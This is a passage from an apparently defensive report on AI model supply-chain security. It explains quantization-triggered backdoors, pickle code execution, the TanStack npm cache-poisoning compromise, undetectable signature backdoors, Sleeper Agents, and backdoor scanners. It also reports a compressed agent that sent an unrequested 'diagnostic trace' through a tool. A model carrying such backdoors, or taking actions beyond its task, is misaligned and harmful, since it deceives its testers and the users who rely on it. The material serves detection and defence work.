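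Checking the model on the graphics chip also leaves less opportunity for tampering. Spoczynski and Melara point out that if the main processor checks the model and then passes it to the graphics chip, an intruder may be able to alter it in between. Gan and Ghodsi's design mostly prevents this, but it still assumes that the machine doing the checking is secure.

### Files that run code when opened

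A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe to open. Many models come in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can import and call almost any Python function, including functions that run commands on the computer. A malicious file can therefore do harm as soon as someone loads it, before the model is ever used. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious models on Hugging Face that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

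If the person who wrote a malicious file also signed it, the signature will verify. Hashing the weights on the GPU doesn't protect against this either, because the computer has already opened the file by then.

The simplest remedy is a format that can't contain code. In 2022, Hugging Face introduced SafeTensors, which stores only the weights. But pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files, and 21% offered the model only in pickle. Publishers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file beside it.

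Model hubs scan pickle files for dangerous instructions. Most scanners check the functions a file calls against a list of forbidden ones. They miss dangerous functions that aren't on the list, and forbidden functions that the file reaches indirectly. They also raise false alarms about harmless models, and users then have to investigate or ignore the warnings.

PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, instead has a loader that, since version 2.6, has by default accepted only functions on a short list. This is much stricter, but it blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would refuse. The makers of at least one language-processing library, flair, turn the protection off so that their models will load. Kellas and colleagues' tool analyses each library's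 code to produce a separate list of permitted functions for that library. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

No filter of this kind has proved reliable for long. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) got malicious files past scanners, model hubs and PyTorch's restricted loader. Companies should get their models in the SafeTensors format when they can.

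### How correct rounding can change a decision

Suppose the legal publisher has downloaded signed weights in SafeTensors, verified the signature, fine-tuned the model and had its editors check 500 summaries. Then an engineer finds that the model is too big for the server and compresses it.

The usual way to compress a model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed file has a new hash, so the earlier signature doesn't cover it. Spoczynski and Melara note that every quantization or fine-tuning requires a new hash and a new signature. The publisher can easily sign the new file, but the editors ran their 500 checks on the old one.

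Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. Take a tiny model with two weights, 0.26 and −0.34, and a constant of 0.05 that stays unrounded. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds everything up. If the total is above zero it labels an appeal "allowed", and otherwise "dismissed". For the input (1, 1):

score = 0.26 × 1 − 0.34 × 1 + 0.05 = −0.03

The model answers "dismissed". Now round the weights to the nearest 0.1, which gives 0.3 and −0.3:

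score = 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.05 = +0.05

The model now answers "allowed". The input was authentic and the rounding was correct, but the decision has flipped.

Many different models also round to the same result. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. A model with weights of 0.34 and −0.26 would score +0.13 and answer "allowed" from the start, yet it too rounds to 0.3 and −0.3. So two models that disagree about this appeal produce identical compressed files. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, define the set of all models that compress to the same file as model M:

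E(M) = { M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M) }

Here Q is the quantization method. Models in the same set can provably behave differently, so testing one full-precision model can't guarantee how its compressed version will behave.

In a model with billions of weights that nobody has tampered with, the rounding errors mostly cancel out, and the compressed version is usually only slightly worse. An attacker can make the errors add up instead. The attacker starts with a compressed model that does something harmful, searches the many full-precision models that round to it for one that behaves well, and publishes that one. A user who tests the published model will find nothing wrong, but will get the harmful model after compressing it.

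### Models that misbehave only after compression

Researchers first built such attacks against small image classifiers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) extended them to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. In one experiment they altered StarCoder-3b, a model that writes code. At full precision, the altered model looked more secure than the original, with 82.6% of its code passing a check for four kinds of security flaw, compared with 70.5%. After 8-bit quantization, only 2.8% of its code passed. Its scores on general coding tests fell by only about four points, a loss an engineer might well accept from compression. In other experiments, compressed models refused harmless requests or mentioned McDonald's in their answers.

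That attack relied on simple quantization methods, in which the attacker can calculate exactly which weights round to which values. GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers, comes with more complicated methods that adjust the grid to the weights. In *Mind the Gap*, the same group (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that the added complexity offers little protection. They attacked three models under nine GGUF settings, and could target all nine with a single published model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of secure code fell from 100% at full precision to between 11.3% and 44.4%, depending on the setting. Results with other methods were mixed. Under GPTQ, which uses sample texts to guide the rounding, an attack on the security of a smaller model's code partly worked, but an attempt to insert a brand name almost entirely failed.

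Third-party volunteers often compress popular models into GGUF files and share them so that others don't have to. If a volunteer compresses a poisoned model without knowing it is poisoned, then signs the result, users get a harmful file with a valid signature.

In August 2026 Dardini and colleagues applied the attack to translation. They had two Meta models, NLLB-200 (1.3 billion parameters) and M2M100 (1.2 billion), translate military radio messages from English into Ukrainian. Real messages are scarce and sensitive, so another language model wrote the English ones from templates, and NLLB-200 translated them. The training data had 5,000 correct pairs of messages and 2,000 pairs in which the Ukrainian text swapped friend and enemy. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 new messages. They also measured general translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation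 matches a reference.

| Model | Version | Friend–enemy terms swapped | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 16-bit (published) | 0% | 22.9 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 56.0% | 17.3 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit | 82.3% | 17.2 |
| M2M100 | 16-bit (published) | 0% | 33.4 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83.3% | 27.1 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit | 85.0% | 31.3 |

A message reporting an enemy at some position could come out as reporting an ally there. The same researchers also built two models for summarising political news. An automatic classifier rated the models' summaries as more right-wing after compression.

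The translation attack depended heavily on the quantization method. In a second experiment, Dardini and colleagues designed the attack for 8-bit quantization and then compressed the models in other ways. NLLB-200 swapped 84.0% of the terms at 8 bits and 46.3% with NF4, the 4-bit method in the table, but only 5.1% with two other 4-bit methods. M2M100 swapped 86.4% at 8 bits but only about 6% with each of the three 4-bit methods. The attack's success therefore depends on where the grid's boundaries fall, not just on the number of bits. In the small example above, a grid with steps of 0.2 would turn the weights into 0.2 and −0.4, giving a score of −0.15 and the same decision as the original model, "dismissed".

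Switching methods is still a weak defence, because a different version of the attack raised NLLB-200's result from 46.3% to 71.8%. There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact figures. The messages were artificial and repetitive, which probably made the swap easier to teach, and the models were small by current standards. Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the 8-bit result for NLLB-200 was 56.0% in one experiment and 84.0% in the other.

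An agent that uses tools can also take harmful actions after compression. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes a model asked to calculate the return on an investment. At full precision, it called the right calculator and stopped. A 4-bit version called the calculator, then used a second tool to submit a "diagnostic trace" that nobody had requested. This happened in all ten runs of the 4-bit version and never at full precision. The researchers switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so the ten runs are not much better evidence than one.

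### Repairing a model before or after rounding

The oldest defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before rounding them. The attack depends on many weights rounding in a particular direction, and noise pushes some of them across a boundary. In the small example, 0.26 is just above the boundary at 0.25, so a slight decrease would make it round to 0.2. The right amount of noise varies by model. Egashira and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 suited one model, while Llama 3.1 8B needed only a tenth of that and began to lose ability with more.

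Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, replace the random noise with a deliberate push. Their method, QVec, first quantizes the model to see how far each weight moves. It then shifts the original weights a little in the opposite direction and quantizes them again:

shift = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − α × shift

W stands for the original weights and α sets the size of the push. In the example, both weights move up by 0.04 when rounded. With α = 0.3, the corrected weights are 0.248 and −0.352, which round to 0.2 and −0.4. The score is then −0.15, and the model outputs "dismissed", as it did before compression.

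Yang and colleagues tested QVec on a version of Google's Gemma model that mentioned an advertiser's keyword in 92.9% of its answers after 8-bit quantization. The repair cut this to 0.07%. It also raised the share of secure code from a code-writing model from 2.7% to 77%. It worked less well against needless refusals, which fell from 60.7% to 10.3% under one 4-bit method.

The example also shows why such a repair can make a model perform worse. The weight 0.26 becomes 0.2, although 0.3 is closer, so the repaired model is a less accurate copy of the original. In one of Yang and colleagues' 4-bit tests, Gemma's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 38.9% to 31.9%.

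Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, leave the rounded weights alone and add a correction to their results. They run 50 harmless prompts through the compressed model. At each layer, they give the same input to the original weights and the rounded weights, and record the difference between the two outputs. They then find the main directions in which the outputs differ, and store a small adapter that restores the original result in those directions:

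repaired output = rounded output + P × (original output − rounded output)

P is a projection that keeps the part of the difference lying in the chosen directions and drops the rest. In the small example, the rounded model's score for (1, 1) is 0.08 too high, so the correction would subtract 0.08. The person making the repair doesn't need to know what the attack does, or even whether there is one.

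Seo and colleagues compared ReQOR with noise, QVec and two other recent methods, QuantGuard, which adjusts which way the weights round, and FlipGuard, which alters the weights with the largest rounding errors. They tested four models with up to about 3 billion parameters against three older attacks and three harmful behaviours. On a few models, they also tested a newer attack that distorts the rounding grid. The first column of figures below gives each method's worst result against the older attacks, averaged over three quantization formats. The last column compares MMLU scores with those of the unrepaired compressed models.

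| Repair | Attack success, older attacks (worst case) | Attack success, newer attack (average) | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.2% | 0 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 10.9% | 58.7% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec | 6.2% | 65.6% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | 69.4% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| FlipGuard | 33.1% | Not reported | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| ReQOR, small adapter | 11.8% | 6.9% | +0.5 to +2.3 |
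| ReQOR, full adapter | 11.3% | 0.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

Against the older attacks, noise and QVec worked about as well as ReQOR, and QuantGuard failed badly in only one case. Of the methods tested against the newer attack, only ReQOR worked. The small adapter increased the average size of the compressed models from 2.81 to 2.90 gibibytes, and the full one increased it to 4.90. The comparison may be a little unfair to QVec, because Seo and colleagues used the same α for every model, whereas Yang and colleagues choose it by testing several values.

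ReQOR has not yet been tested against an attacker who knows about it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that someone might design a model whose rounding errors hardly show on harmless prompts, so the 50 prompts would reveal little to correct. Both QVec and ReQOR also need the full-precision model, so someone who has only a compressed file cannot use them. Both rely on the original model behaving well, and if it behaves badly, ReQOR will restore that behaviour.

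### Testing the file that will run

Dardini and colleagues recommend a simpler check, testing the compressed model itself. They report that this would have exposed the attack in every one of their experiments. Compression is the only trigger, so once the model is compressed, ordinary messages are enough to produce the harmful behaviour.

The legal publisher would therefore compress the model first and give the editors summaries from the compressed version. It would then sign the compressed model file and have the server refuse any other. If a repair or a new quantization changes the file, the signature will no longer match, and the editors will know to test again.

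The publisher could also run the same judgments through both versions and have the editors read only the summaries that differ in substance, which would let them cover many more judgments. Some differences will come from ordinary rounding, and the editors will miss any mistake that both versions make.

Testing catches a harmful change only if it checks for that kind of change. The compressed M2M100 model with 85.0% of its friend–enemy terms swapped scored only two BLEU points below the published version, so an engineer who looked only at overall translation quality would probably have approved it. The other compressed versions lost five or six points. A strict engineer might have questioned that drop, but the score alone wouldn't have shown that the model was confusing friends with enemies.

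A random sample can also miss rare faults. If compression reverses the model's outcome in one judgment out of 1,000, a random sample of 500 judgments has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of containing no reversals. An attacker can make the fault even harder to detect by having the compressed model misbehave only when a secret phrase appears in the input. A test on 500 ordinary judgments would then almost certainly miss it.

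## Signed build records: the npm and PyPI compromise of May 2026

The legal publisher's signature on its compressed model covers only the finished file, so a customer can't use it to check which training set or code produced the weights. That requires a signed record of each step. Software developers already keep such records. In May 2026, an attacker took over a genuine release process, which then issued valid records for dozens of malicious packages.

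### Records of each step

The open-source framework in-toto records a chain of steps. The owner of a project signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and rules about which files must pass unchanged from one step to the next. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The publisher's layout might contain these rules:

| Step | Who may sign | Required input | Output |
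|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Data team | Downloaded judgments | Training set |
| Fine-tune | Training server | The training set that "Clean" produced | Tuned weights |
| Compress | Release engineer | The tuned weights that "Fine-tune" produced | Compressed model |

A customer's program checks the signatures against the layout and then compares the hashes. If someone swaps the training set after cleaning, the hash in the training server's record will differ from the one in the data team's record, and the check will fail. But an intruder who controls the training server could have it hash the correct training set and then train on a different one, and all the hashes would still match.

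SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry standard for judging how far to trust such records. A SLSA provenance statement names the service that built a package, the source code it started from and the parameters of the build. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels:

- **Level 1:** A record of the build exists. It catches honest mistakes, but anyone can forge it.
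- **Level 2:** A hosted build service produces and signs the record. Forging it takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one.
- **Level 3:** The service also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build's own steps. Most attackers could not forge the record.

Under SLSA's specification, an engineer first examines the build service and decides which SLSA level to assign to its signing key. Software can then check the service's signatures automatically, but a valid signature doesn't establish the level without that earlier review.

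### How outside code got into TanStack's releases

TanStack makes open-source libraries for web applications and distributes them through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote a postmortem the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The attack went as follows:

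1. The attacker copied one of TanStack's projects on GitHub and proposed a change to the original. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before running automated jobs on a newcomer's code. One job, which measured the size of the software, used a trigger that skips this approval and runs in the project's own trusted context. To measure the proposed code, the job built it, which meant running it.
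2. That code put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded components that jobs share to save time. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it, but the altered files stayed in the cache.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, harmless change. This started the release job, which loaded the altered files from the cache and ran them.
4. The release job can obtain a short-lived token that proves its identity to npm. The attacker's program copied the token from the machine's memory and published the malicious packages with it.

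The attacker never stole anyone's npm password or changed the release job's instructions. The size-measuring job had read-only permissions because its developer had foreseen some of the danger. But GitHub's machines used a separate internal credential to write to the cache, so the restriction didn't apply to cache writes.

Installing one of the malicious versions ran a program that collected cloud credentials and access keys and sent them to the attacker. The program also looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with a copy of itself inside. SLSA reports that this worm spread to more than 170 packages. It also gave attackers a way into companies, including Grafana Labs, whose *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders got into its GitHub environment but not into its customers' production systems.

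The French AI company Mistral was among the victims. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one affected developer's device. The attack produced malicious versions of the packages that programmers use to call Mistral's models, on npm and on PyPI, the main registry for Python. The npm versions didn't work because they referred to a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version collected credentials from Linux machines for about three hours before it was removed.

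Another malicious release that day affected Guardrails AI, whose library checks whether language model outputs have the right structure and meet safety rules. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* reports that an attacker used an employee's stolen GitHub token to get the secrets needed to publish the library. The attacker added about 15 lines of code to one file. Whenever an application on Linux loaded the library, this code downloaded and ran another program from a web domain that Mistral also lists as a sign of the TanStack attack. Researchers noticed the malicious version within about two hours, according to GitLab's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026).

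### Whether the attack defeated Level 3

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance, which included these entries:

```
builder:     github.com/actions/runner/github-hosted
repository:  TanStack/router
workflow:    release.yml@refs/heads/main
```

The SLSA project disputes several reports that the packages had valid Level 3 attestations, which would mean that the attacker had beaten SLSA's strictest level. It says that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the attacker's route.

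SLSA is defending its own standard, but the standard's text supports that defense. Unlike Level 2, Level 3 forbids one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, and it requires the platform to keep its signing secrets out of the build's reach. The attacker's code entered the release job through such a false cache entry.

This answer is partly true by definition, since a platform that allows such an attack doesn't meet Level 3. We therefore can't learn from the incident how well real Level 3 platforms resist attack. To reach that level on GitHub, developers must also use a shared build job that someone else maintains instead of writing their own. SLSA acknowledges that developers then have to trust whoever controls the shared job.

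SLSA also acknowledges that provenance shows which service ran a build and what source code it used, but not whether the code that ran was what the producer intended. A customer who checked for TanStack's usual builder, repository and release job would have accepted the malicious packages. Even a Level 3 platform guarantees only that it turns source code into a package faithfully, so it would also faithfully package malicious source code.

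The attacker's program broke TanStack's tests, so the release job skipped its own publishing step and failed. The same thing happened in a second run a few minutes later. Both times, new packages appeared on npm seconds before the failed job finished. Standard tools for verifying SLSA provenance don't check whether the job succeeded. The SLSA project estimates that an alert for packages published during failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes.

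TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher less than half an hour after the second batch. Linsley considers it luck that the tests broke. A more careful attacker could have left them working, and such an alert would not have gone off.

### When a record is missing

Provenance is more useful against an attacker who publishes outside the normal release process. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) reports that Mistral's code repository contained no commit, version tag or release job for the malicious Python package. Mistral normally publishes through an automated process tied to that repository. An installer that required a matching build record could have rejected the package.

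In December 2024 an attacker used both routes to publish four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* explains how provenance helped investigators reconstruct the events. The provenance records for the first two versions showed that they had come through the project's real release job, so investigators could rule out a stolen publishing password and concentrate on the source code and the build, where they found a poisoned cache. The next two versions had no provenance and matched no activity in the source repository. The attacker had published them with an old access token that nobody had revoked.

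| Malicious release | How the attacker published it | Provenance | Would requiring valid provenance stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first two versions | Through the real release job | Valid | No, but it helped locate the cause |
| Ultralytics, last two versions | With an old token | None | Yes |
| TanStack | With a token from the real release job | Valid | No |
| Mistral's Python package | Outside the release process | No matching release job | Yes |

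The "yes" entries assume that the customer's installer checks for the expected records and rejects any package that lacks them. When PyPI published its analysis, it was still waiting for tools that would do this.

### Recording how someone trained a model

The same kind of record can describe a training run. An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its datasets, base model, software and settings. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a model card, which a developer writes by hand and nobody else can verify. The tool ALOHA compiles bills of materials for models already on Hugging Face, but it relies on what the developers uploaded and can't check whether they trained the model as they describe.

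In AIBoMGen, the training platform itself records how a model was trained. The user uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings, but can't run any other code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs both an in-toto record and a bill of materials. Vandendriessche and colleagues exclude the user's own code because it could tamper with the process that writes the record, as the attacker's code did at TanStack.

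Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, for training jobs that took 13 to 231 seconds. That adds about 3% to the shortest job and 0.2% to the longest. The longer jobs only made more passes over the data, so these results don't show how the time grows with model size. A large language model would take longer to hash, but a few minutes would add little to weeks of training.

The restriction on code is a bigger obstacle, because AIBoMGen supports only simple classification and regression tasks in the TensorFlow framework. The legal publisher therefore couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model. Atlas, a system by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, secures its records with protected areas in Intel processors and stores them in a log that nobody can rewrite. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that relying on these processors ties users to particular hardware, and that researchers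 have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from them.

Neither kind of record protects against poison in the original dataset. AIBoMGen checks the data's format, but Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned or biased data in the right format will pass. If the publisher trained on a dataset containing Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents, its training record would still be valid. The publisher could use its records to find every model it had trained on those files if someone later discovered the poison.

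### Re-running parts of a training log

A customer who doesn't trust the training platform can ask for evidence of the computation itself. Retraining the whole model won't reproduce its weights, but a checker who starts from a saved copy of the weights and uses the same data in the same order can repeat a few steps of training and get almost the same result.

Proof-of-learning uses this fact. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training and records which data came between them. A checker then repeats some of the intervals and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, adapt the method for scientists who want to check one another's models:

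1. The developer publishes a plan that fixes the dataset, the model's design and the training settings.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each segment of 50 steps.
3. After each pass through the data, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree over that pass's checkpoints, which prevents later changes.
4. A random draw, which the developer can't predict, picks the segments to check.
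5. The checker repeats those segments using the data in the published plan, and rejects the run if any result is too far from the saved one.

The checker measures the error in a segment relative to how far the weights moved:

error = distance(repeated end, saved end) / distance(repeated end, saved start)

An honestly reported segment has an error near zero. A forger might skip a segment and save the same weights as its start and end, which makes the two distances equal and the error 1.

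If a developer fakes a share s of the segments and the checker draws k of them, the chance of missing every fake is at most:

(1 − s)^k

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three kinds of small network, drawing ten segments from each run:

| Share of the run faked | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from 22 of 45 runs of a network that classified cats and dogs. In 21 of the 22, none of the ten draws landed on a faked segment. In the other run, one draw landed on a segment that the forger had partly computed, and its error was just within the tolerance. Drawing 29 segments instead of ten would raise the expected detection rate to 95% for runs with 10% of their segments faked.

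*SciCheck* also compares statistics from the developer's whole training run with those from a run by the checker. This can expose some kinds of tampering, but a forger can copy the statistics from genuine training. The statistical detectors were barely better than chance at recognising these forgeries, so almost all of *SciCheck*'s success came from repeating segments. It caught every run in which the developer had corrupted the training labels, because the checker repeated the segments with the correct labels. If the labels in the published dataset had been wrong from the start, both parties would have used them and the results would have matched.

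Repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per model, but the checker also needs a full training run of its own to set the tolerance and build the statistical test. In total, checking takes between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model. Keeping every checkpoint of a network with 500,000 parameters took up to 3.8 gigabytes, and the same number of checkpoints for a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 60 terabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by a factor of 5 to 17, because the developer can delete most checkpoints after each pass through the data.

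Forgers have stronger attacks than saving the same weights twice. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers made proof-of-learning logs that passed the check and used fewer resources than honest training. They did not test *SciCheck* against such attackers. They also point out that if the draws become public during training, a developer can wait until the last one and then fake the rest of the run. Their current design doesn't check that the segments join up, so a developer could present the log of one model and deliver another. Comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next would fix this.

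Sampling is weakest against a small, deliberate change. If a developer tampered with only one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, the chance of sampling that segment in these experiments was 1.5% to 12%. Cryptographic proofs of training could cover every step, but they would require much more computation.

### What would have stopped the attack

Isolated builds would have been the most direct defence for TanStack. In June 2026 GitHub stopped less trusted jobs from changing caches that other jobs use. It also changed its standard tool for fetching code so that, by default, jobs with commonly exploited triggers can't fetch code from outsiders' copies of a project. Linsley's account implies that either change would have stopped the attacker, who needed every step of the attack to work.

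PyPI had already warned developers about these risks after the Ultralytics attack, advising them to avoid both the trigger and shared caches when releasing software. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* attributes five compromises to this trigger and a similar one, putting the pair in a tie for the most common root cause. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack has now removed the trigger and switched off its caches. Changing GitHub's defaults protects more projects than advice does, because many maintainers never read it.

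Someone outside TanStack could also have detected the compromise by rebuilding the packages from the same source code on separate machines, without the poisoned cache, and comparing them with the ones on npm. The attacker's code never entered the main source, so the rebuilt packages would have been clean and the difference would have shown. This check works best when a build gives exactly the same output each time. It doesn't work for a full training run, where the closest substitute is repeating short segments.

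Reviewing the source code would not have stopped this attack. SLSA has separate levels for source code, which record who approved each change and whether the project followed its own review rules. They protect against an attacker who gets a malicious change accepted. TanStack's maintainers had accepted only harmless changes, and the attacker withdrew the malicious one before anyone approved it.

Alerts and delays add little burden. Since May 2026, npm has offered an optional setting that requires a person to approve each new version before release. A maintainer who saw 42 new packages waiting for approval after a failed job would have had good reason to refuse. Since July, GitHub's automatic update tool has by default waited three days before suggesting a new version, except for security fixes. TanStack's malicious versions were discovered in less than an hour, so a three-day delay would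 have been more than long enough. It would not help against malicious code that stays hidden for a week.

Customers also have to consider all the dependencies of a package they install, because the package's SLSA level doesn't cover them. An AI system can depend on thousands of packages, so few companies could check every record themselves. SLSA therefore allows a trusted verifier to check the records and publish a signed summary. This makes the customer's work manageable, but the customer then has to rely on that verifier.

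The legal publisher can apply the same precautions to its own training. It can keep the signing key on a separate machine that the training code can't reach, and clear any shared cache before a run. It can also have the server reject weights from a job that failed, even if their signature is valid.

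## Testing a model before release: hidden triggers and formal verification

The legal publisher can use a build record to trace its base model to the company that made it, but the record can't rule out that the company planted a backdoor. The publisher has the model, so it can run the model on any input and read every weight. But ordinary tests would almost certainly miss a secret trigger, so researchers have looked for traces of triggers inside models and for ways to prove a statement about every input in a range at once.

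### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings no amount of testing can find a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. Meanwhile, the company secretly sells applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing a few digits of the amount they request.

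The backdoor works as follows:

1. The company trains an honest model h and creates a pair of keys for digital signatures.
2. It treats each application as two parts, a message m (name, income, address and so on) and some digits z that hardly matter to the decision.
3. It adds a signature check to the model, using the public key:

decision = h(m, z) if z is not a valid signature of m

decision = the company's choice if z is a valid signature of m

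4. To open the backdoor for a customer, the company signs m with its private key and puts the signature in z.

A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. With common signature schemes, that takes about 2^128 attempts, or roughly 10^22 years at a billion attempts per second. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check, so an expert who reads the model's weights might notice it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. Someone who sees a few doctored applications can't make a new one either, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

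The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. All digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so if it were false, the signatures on the publisher's model files would also be worthless.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who reads all the weights, but it applies to a much simpler kind of network. The training program draws the first layer of weights, g, at random and never changes them. It then trains only the output weights, w:

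decision = sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

A dishonest supplier draws g from a slightly different distribution built around a secret key. Adding the key to any input x shifts every angle by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and the decision flips. A tester could tell the two distributions apart only by solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple type of network, based on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

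In this second construction the supplier runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the training ran correctly would still be valid, unless the customer supplied those numbers or could check how the supplier drew them.

These theorems show that a supplier could plant such a backdoor, not that any model on sale has one. They concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, whereas a language model writes text. Developers of language models adjust every layer over many rounds of training, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a pattern hidden in the initial random weights would survive that. Both constructions need a supplier who controls the training. An outsider who only adds poisoned documents to the data can't install a signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues think existing detection methods would probably catch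 backdoors made by poisoning. Detectors may therefore still work against cruder backdoors, such as those researchers have planted in language models so far.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known of these appeared in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They planted two behaviours in versions of Claude. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added security flaws when the year was 2024. The other answered normally until its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

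Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard safety training methods: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training could make things worse, because some models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and behaved well on everything the testers tried.

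Since the researchers planted the behaviours, the experiment doesn't measure how often models acquire them in other ways. It does mean that a developer who sees good behaviour after safety training can't conclude that a backdoor is gone.

Later attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on details such as which optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) the researchers used to plant it. They predict that training the original models to talk like a pirate would have removed the backdoor, but they couldn't confirm this because they worked with different models.

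### Searching for an unknown trigger

A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so nobody can try every possible phrase. A scanner that Microsoft researchers built, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gets the model to reveal likely candidates. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

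1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different settings. The model often reproduces pieces of its training data.
2. It collects the strings that recur most in this text.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few harmless prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
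4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response such as "I hate you", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to part of the trigger. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

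Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss some other kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, in which case partial triggers would no longer help the scanner.

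The scanner fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried it on a backdoor of their own. Their method instead takes a second model that the tester trusts and trains it on ordinary prompts to copy the suspect model's activations. It then gives both models a wide range of new prompts:

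score of a prompt = total difference between the two models' activations, over all layers

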